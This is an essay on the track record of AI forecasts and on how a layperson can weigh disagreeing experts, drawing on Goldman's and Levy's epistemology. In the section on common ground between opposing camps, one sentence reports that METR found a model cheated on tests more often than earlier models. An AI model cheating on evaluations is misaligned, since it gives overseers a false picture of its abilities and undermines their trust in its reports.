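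The scenario's writers graded it themselves, and they have a reputation at stake. Still, the 65% they reported is considerably closer to the scenario's predicted pace of 100% than to the 0% that someone expecting AI to stand still would have predicted.

#### How the trend lines did

We can test METR's trend lines in the same way. In February 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of an hour. The next month, Kwa and colleagues published a long-run doubling time of 207 days, which implied a horizon of about 3.4 hours by February 2026. Their faster trend, based on a few recent models, doubled about every four months and implied 8 hours, but METR trusted it less. Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours, with an interval that began at 5 hours. The faster trend's estimate was well within that interval, while the long-run trend was too slow.

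Recent trend lines, and people who follow them closely, have the best record of predicting AI test scores a year or two ahead. Expert medians come next, and superforecasters have usually come last. A pollster who scored the public against superforecasters in 2022 would have used forecasts that gave, on average, less than a 10% chance to what happened. If the standard had been a 10% forecast, a person who thought AI had a 60% chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 would have had an excess loss of 0.25, even though she was closer to the truth.

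### Revenue, use and productivity

Forecasts about the economy are scarcer, and they have missed in both directions.

The bullish forecasters in AI Digest's survey badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure, the worst result in the survey. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third among the 421 participants, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had likewise been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue.

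The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI doesn't think this explains the miss, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion.

Extending each company's trend would have worked better. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's roughly threefold. Applying those rates to Anthropic's $0.9 billion and OpenAI's $5.5 billion gives a total of about $25 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and that OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August 2026. These growth rates are much easier to choose now than they were in 2024, though, and few forecasters would bet on any company growing tenfold for another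 year.

*AI 2027* was closer. It forecast $18 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also forecast $55 billion for the leading company by the end of 2026, which Anthropic had already passed by July if Reuters' source is right.

Professional analysts have had similar trouble forecasting sales at the companies that supply AI data centres. Between March and August 2026 they raised their consensus forecast of memory-chip revenue at Micron, an American manufacturer, by 16.5% for the 2026 financial year and 50% for 2027. S&P Global (2026) compares this with 2023, when analysts kept raising their forecasts for Nvidia's data-centre sales. Forecasters who keep raising their estimates started too low, although the revised figures are still forecasts, not actual results.

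Spending on AI has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected, but the results have mostly fallen short of forecasts. Economists and machine learning experts predicted that AI would save programmers a lot of time in METR's early-2025 trial, but it slowed them down. The trial was small, but it is one of the few controlled experiments to measure AI's effect on work after economists and AI experts had forecast it.

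Forecasters have also overestimated how much the public would care about AI. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. In the August grading of *AI 2027*, the prediction about public attention also had the biggest error, though the graders suspect they chose a poor measure.

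Business adoption has been the easiest of these to predict, at least over six months. American firms' forecasts of their own AI use have closely matched later counts. Firms know their own plans, and a six-month forecast doesn't have to allow for much change. No panel or market has a comparable record on adoption.

Economic forecasts about AI have been both too high and too low, so no general correction applies to them. A poll about how many firms will use AI next year can reasonably use the firms' own plans as its standard. Neither economists nor AI experts have yet shown that they predict AI's effects on productivity and jobs well enough to serve as a standard.

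### Forecasts decades ahead

Broad predictions of human-level AI have usually been too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Some recent predictions have also been too early. *2025 in AI predictions* collects named people's claims about that year and judges several of the boldest false or mostly false. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that proves theorems as competently as he does.

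The 95 predictions that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected, most of them from the second half of the 20th century or later, are the closest thing to a long-run record. More than a third put AI between 16 and 25 years away when they were made, and the spreadsheet error in the study didn't affect this finding. If people in the 1960s and people in the 2000s both expected AI in about 20 years, their forecasts probably reflect how far ahead people like to look more than they reflect AI itself.

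We can't turn this collection into an accuracy score, though. By most definitions, human-level AI has not arrived, so we can only score the predictions whose dates have passed, and all of those are wrong. The later ones may turn out to be right or wrong. LEAP's early misses have the opposite problem, because only low forecasts could fail there.

Some narrower long-range predictions can now be checked. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. That took until the 2020s, about 20 years longer than he expected. In a 2024 experiment, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 made a shorter-range forecast that was slightly too late. They gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots could arguably do it by 2023.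 Two examples are too few to establish a track record, and nobody was appointed to judge the essays.

In two datasets, forecasters' short-run accuracy had little relation to their long-run views, so it gives little help in choosing among those views while long-run outcomes are missing. In the 2022 tournament, the quarter of participants who were most accurate on the resolved questions had no consistently different views about the risks humanity faces by 2100, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

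This makes sense if the long-run dispute is about something short-run questions don't cover. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. He can agree with a fast-timelines forecaster about next year's scores and still think the scores are a poor guide to general ability.

People who work on these forecasts full-time also change their minds quickly. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project lengthened their timelines during 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median forecast for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

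No standard has a record that justifies relying on it for AGI or other questions decades away, and the evidence so far doesn't show which forecaster is best. The next outcomes from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030 and won't settle this either. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, which are both bad, though the experts' is less so. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will score better by only 0.008.

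## What a layperson can defensibly believe in the meantime

People need some view of AI long before anyone can score the forecasts for 2040, if only to choose a course of study or decide how to vote. Few can judge the technical arguments, so in practice they have to choose whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper that started a long debate, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. She can't answer the question herself and must make up her mind before she could become an expert. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reasons to believe one of them more than the other.

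He suggests five things the layperson could look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

### Goldman's five sources, applied to AI

#### Arguments

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can check it. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, so a novice can rarely follow an argument to its conclusion. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as a modest sign that the first expert knows more.

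This test does little to settle how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions are slow to trust AI with important decisions. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that people have gone around the institutions, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project answers that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

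Each side has an answer to the other's points, so a novice who counts unanswered objections would judge them equal. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the other side's reply mostly doesn't address their arguments, and that the two sides don't agree on what their main disagreements are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, says that a well-prepared debater will usually look better than an expert who isn't good at debating.

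#### Counting heads

Agreement among experts is easier to observe than the quality of their arguments, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose a novice gives a milestone a 30% chance. A researcher then predicts that it will happen, and people like him make that prediction 60% of the time when the milestone is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't. His prediction is twice as likely if the milestone is coming, so it doubles the odds and raises her belief to 46%. A second researcher makes the same prediction. How much further the novice should go depends on how the second researcher formed her view:

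| The second researcher… | Chance she agrees if the first is right | Chance she agrees if he is wrong | Novice's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| works separately and is equally reliable | 60% | 30% | 63% |
| is influenced by him but checks his reasoning | 80% | 60% | 53% |
| usually copies him | 80% | 80% | 46% |

In the last row, her agreement gives the novice no evidence, because she would have agreed just as often if he had been wrong. A guru with a thousand such followers therefore counts as one person. Goldman thinks novices can usually expect some independence among scientists, so near-unanimous agreement is evidence. When the experts are more evenly divided, the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent, and the novice usually can't tell.

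In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument does not always hold, and offers a qualified defence of counting heads. A follower can add some evidence if she chooses carefully whom to follow, since her choice then reflects her own judgement of who is reliable. Coady also uses economists' work on information cascades to show when large numbers do mislead. If the first two people in a line predict an early date, a third person with weak evidence for a later date may reasonably go along with them, and so may everyone after her, so fifty people may end up agreeing because of what the first two knew.

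Independence alone isn't enough either. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that no purely formal proof can establish that more independent groups are more reliable. Ten identical experts working separately would be like checking the same evidence ten times. Wright thinks a range of critical viewpoints is what helps, because people with different skills are more likely to catch one another's mistakes. Agreement about AI among economists, computer scientists and superforecasters is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among the same number of computer scientists, though it is weaker than it looks because they all read METR's charts.

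#### Credentials

Credentials are more useful to a layperson who checks which field they cover. Levy discusses epistemic trespassing, in which experts in one field pass judgement on questions in another. Machine learning researchers risk this when they forecast employment, as do economists when they forecast what AI will be able to do. For questions about AI capabilities, a layperson can reasonably give more weight to people who test AI systems, and for questions about jobs, to labour economists. No single field covers the question of when AGI will arrive, so credentials can't settle it.

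#### Interests

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the nonprofit-funded studies, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A gap that large justifies some suspicion even if every researcher was sincere.

Almost everyone in AI has a stake. Laboratory leaders need investors, Kokotajlo and his co-authors have reputations tied to the scenario in *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book that expands their essay. Levy warns that in most lasting disputes each side accuses the other of bias, and that a novice can't weigh the accusations. But she can notice when people publish something that hurts their own case. OpenAI reported that its agents still failed more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology in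 2026 "eerily accurate", though he was one of their main opponents. They add that his predictions about AI's social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded.

#### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, because a claim that only experts can assess now can become one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have a way of knowing these things that other people lack.

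Many AI forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Recent trend lines have done better at predicting test scores a year or two ahead, but the results don't show that anyone is better at predicting events decades away. A layperson can look up these results without understanding how a neural network works.

#### Levy's reply

Levy accepts that novices use all five sources, but he denies that the sources provide the independent check Goldman wanted. To judge whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether funding has distorted it, a novice would need to know the field. In practice, she relies on credentials from institutions she already trusts. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions follows the same procedure just as carefully and gets the wrong answer.

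Levy's argument is much stronger for AGI than for next year's AI. Anyone can give a chatbot a task from her own job and see how it does, or check whether a forecast for December came true. Levy answers that disputes don't last where results are that easy to check. He is largely right, as few people still argue about whether a chatbot can write a passable essay. But AI forecasts come due every few months, so a novice can keep revising whom she trusts about the next ones.

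### Combining sources that disagree

A layperson may still have several sources that she can't rank. Suppose three sources give the same event chances of 90%, 40% and 10%. The simplest answer is the average, 47%. If she thinks one of the three is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be that one, no other answer has a lower expected excess loss.

She might instead want to limit how badly she could do. Any answer does worst if the source furthest from it is right, so the safest answer is 50%, halfway between the two extremes. Her excess loss is then at most (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16, whichever source is right.

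| Her belief | Excess loss if 90% is right | If 40% is right | If 10% is right | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 47% | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The average and the midpoint are almost the same here, and both are much safer than either extreme. With other numbers they can differ widely. If the sources gave 90%, 12% and 10%, the average would be 37% but the midpoint would still be 50%. The midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, so one unreliable source that gives 0% can move it. A layperson who reasons from the worst case should first drop any source that has been badly wrong about things she can check.

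She can also weight the sources unequally. If she thinks the 90% source has a one-in-two chance of being right and the other two have a one-in-four chance each, her answer should be about 58%.

#### When averaging goes wrong

It makes no sense to average estimates of different things. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI can do a day's programming unaided by 2030, a 40% chance that most programmers will delegate whole days of work to it by then, and a 10% chance that economic growth will exceed 4% a year. All three estimates can be right, but their average, 47%, is not the probability of any event. It makes more sense to link them. If growth above 4% requires this AI capability, and has an 11% chance once the capability exists, its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.11, or about 10%.

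Averages also mislead when sources share their errors. Suppose a forecasting platform, a market whose traders copy the platform, and an AI forecaster that uses both all give a 90% probability, while an expert panel gives 30%. The average of the four is 75%. Counting the three linked forecasts as one source lowers it to 60%.

The average forecast is sometimes too cautious. If three forecasters all start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that raises her estimate to 70%, their average is 70%, but the combined evidence justifies about 93%. This seldom applies to AI, where most forecasters look at the same evidence.

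#### Two futures instead of one average

Averaging quantities is riskier than averaging probabilities. If one camp expects the economy to grow by 2% a year and another expects 20%, the average is 11%, which neither camp thinks likely. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027* may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. A layperson can keep the two futures separate and say how likely she thinks each one is.

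Sarma and colleagues give similar advice to governments. They would replace the question "when will AGI arrive?" with how to prepare for a range of possible futures, and they sort expert opinion into four positions:

| Position | When AGI arrives | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough, with small improvements | late 2020s to early 2030s | urgent work on safety |
| Present methods need some new ideas | mid-2030s to 2040s | build capacity steadily and watch the indicators |
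| Present methods will reach fundamental limits | 2050s or later | avoid preparing too much; fund other approaches |
| Technology may move fast, but the economy won't | no single date | keep capability separate from its effects |

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes three plausible paths for AI progress until 2030. Progress could slow or level off, continue at about its present rate, or speed up dramatically, for example because AI helps with AI research. The report doesn't predict which will happen, and a layperson doesn't have to either.

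### What opponents agree on

The two camps agree about more than their public arguments suggest. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Kapoor and Narayanan then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. The article, which Asterisk published in November 2025, lists 11 points that all six accept.

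Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, by which they mean AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect people to move to other tasks when AI takes over one, and industries to hand over work gradually. They also agree that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all, but they disagree about whether that will happen.

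These are the main forecasts they shared, with events since then that bear on them:

| Forecast in November 2025 | Evidence up to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Businesses will take up AI fairly gradually | The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months |
| AI may beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | The best score on RE-Bench passed the human expert's by the end of 2025; GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the neutral harness |
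| AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight at the end of 2029 | The best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 72.6% at the end of 2025 |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Too early to judge |

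The benchmark forecast looks safe and may even prove too cautious. The agreement on strong AGI has held up worst, and the two sides probably no longer share that forecast. The *AI 2027* side accepted it "only barely" at the time, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A superhuman AI researcher isn't strong AGI, but these forecasters expect progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research.

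The other six points concern safety and policy. Both sides say that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that nobody should yet let AI control critical systems. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any earlier public model it had tested, which fits the first claim. Both sides also want outside auditors, more technical expertise in government and wider use of AI in the economy. They think it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret. METR's assessment of Anthropic, though heavily redacted, was a step towards the openness they want.

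Agreement between opponents is good evidence by Goldman's test, because neither side copies the other and each looks for the other's mistakes. Both sides could still be wrong in the same direction, but a layperson who accepts these points, except the lapsed date, has better-supported beliefs than one who accepts everything either side says.

### A model lay view

The following beliefs would be defensible in November 2026. The ranges are judgements based on the published figures, and a careful person could move either end of a range by several points.

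#### What AI can do now

The best AI systems solve most hard problems whose answers a computer can check, including programming tasks that take a skilled person several hours. They are less reliable at messy work, tasks that call for judgement, and anything that requires operating a computer by looking at its screen. About a quarter of American businesses and more than a third of workers use AI. AI has led programmers to write much more code and publish somewhat more software. It may have made some occupations harder for young people to enter, but it hasn't clearly changed national productivity or total employment.

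Most of this is a matter of record, so a layperson can believe it with confidence until the next survey or test. She should update her beliefs at least once a year, because a belief about AI's abilities that was accurate in 2024 would be badly out of date now.

#### The next two years

| By the end of 2028 | Defensible range | Main evidence | What should change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks | 70–95% likely | METR's trends reach this by early 2027 | A year in which horizons on METR's new, longer tasks barely grow |
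| Share of US businesses using AI | 35–55% | Recent growth | Several surveys in a row showing flat or falling use |
| US economic growth | 2–3.5% a year on average | Economists' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress | Several quarters above 4% without a recession to recover from |

The first range is higher than the forecasts from spring 2026 imply. If the yearly chance is constant, the median expert's date of 2030 implies about a 33% chance by the end of 2028, and the median superforecaster's date implies 50%. But METR's May measurement had already come close to what both groups expected by December. Trend lines also have a better record than forecasters on questions like this one. A person can still reasonably say 50%, but she should be able to explain what will slow the trend.

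The second range comes from extending recent growth in two ways. If the share of businesses using AI keeps rising by about 8 percentage points a year, it will reach about 41% by October 2028. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it will reach about 53%.

#### After 2028

Beyond that, the standards differ so much that only a wide range is defensible. LEAP's median expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the latest one. Metaculus forecasters give a 75% chance that AI will pass their list of tests by late 2036. Each of these forecasts is about something slightly different. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, so they would presumably give AGI less than 20%. A layperson who gives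 human-level AI anything from a 10% to an 80% chance by 2040 is within the range of serious opinion. If she wants one number, 45% keeps her excess loss to at most about 0.12 anywhere in that range.

Sarma's group suggest that the later dates become harder to defend if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or automate more than half of AI research. A layperson can add signs in the other direction. If AI passes nearly every test but businesses start cancelling their subscriptions, she should lower her estimate of its effects. If new models stop improving on new tests for a year or two, she should lower her estimate of its abilities too. Sarma's group warn that if the shortest timelines are right, there may be little time to watch for signs and then act on them.

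### Beliefs that fail by every standard

Wide ranges still exclude a lot. These beliefs are too dismissive by any standard in use:

- **"AI has stopped improving."** METR's horizons and Epoch's index both show rapid progress, expert panels have mostly been surprised by how fast it was, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising.
- **"Hardly anyone uses it."** The lowest official count under the current question was 17% of US businesses a year ago, and AI companies' revenue has more than doubled since.
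- **"Human-level AI is certain never to arrive."** Only about 4% of researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that nobody could ever build AGI. Someone who gives it no chance by 2050 has an excess loss of 0.16 against LEAP's median expert, and more against nearly everyone else.

These are too credulous:

- **"AI already does most people's jobs."** Nine in ten executives in a four-country survey reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms, and AI agents still fail many tasks that take a person a few hours.
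- **"A model that aces a test for a job can do the job."** Both sides of the *Common Ground* article accept that scores run ahead of usefulness. They disagree only about how far.
- **"AGI is certain by the end of 2027."** Metaculus forecasters give their version of AGI only about a 25% chance by March 2028, which makes certainty an excess loss of about 0.56. Even the AI Futures Project's forecasters make their early dates conditional on nobody slowing progress down.

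The claims about the present are indefensible even to people who think beliefs can't be scored until the outcome is known, because the outcomes of these claims are already known. The predictions are indefensible because they are stated as certain. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive in 2027, or probably won't arrive this century, holds a minority view, but it is defensible if she can say what would change her mind.

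### "A range that wide says nothing"

An estimate of "somewhere between 10% and 80%" is often enough to decide what to do, even though it is a poor answer to when AGI will arrive. Suppose a 35-year-old is tempted to stop paying into her pension because she thinks AI will soon make money irrelevant. Even if human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, there is a 20% chance that it won't, and money may well matter in many futures where it does. Retiring with no savings would be much worse for her than having less to spend now, so she should keep paying whether the chance is 10% or 80%.

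Other choices depend on where in the range the truth lies. Six years of training for a job that is mostly desk work might be a good investment if the chance is 10% and a bad one if it is 80%. Given that range, she has reason to look for a plan she can change later, such as a shorter course or a qualification that several occupations accept. She would not have seen that risk from a single confident forecast.

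The objection also applies less to the near future, where the ranges are much narrower. A range such as "35% to 55% of businesses by late 2028" could easily turn out to be wrong, which suggests it is informative.

### "Laypeople should just defer to the experts"

Another objection is that a layperson should not weigh any of this. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts. Levy goes further and says that a novice who decides who is right in a lasting expert dispute is doing something like epistemic trespassing, and that her conclusion is at least as unreliable as that of an expert judging outside her own field.

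Where the experts agree, a layperson should believe them. Where they disagree, "defer to the experts" doesn't tell her which ones to follow. If she picks one because she likes his podcast, she is judging the dispute on weaker grounds than Goldman's five sources of evidence. Spreading her belief across the range of serious opinion is closer to deference than choosing a favourite, because she doesn't claim to know who is right.

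The model view departs from the expert median only on eight-hour software tasks, where it leans towards the trend lines. Levy might call that trespassing, but the departure is based on a record of forecasts and results that anyone can look up, and it applies only to questions that the record covers.

Complete deference would also waste what laypeople know better than the experts. A nurse knows better than a forecaster in San Francisco whether her hospital's new AI system saves her time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe meeting people in charge of AI strategy at companies in various industries who had come to expect slow, hard adoption from their own observations, but had started to doubt themselves because of the hype. If everyone in their position had deferred to the most confident voices, the experts would have lost some of their best evidence about how AI is spreading.
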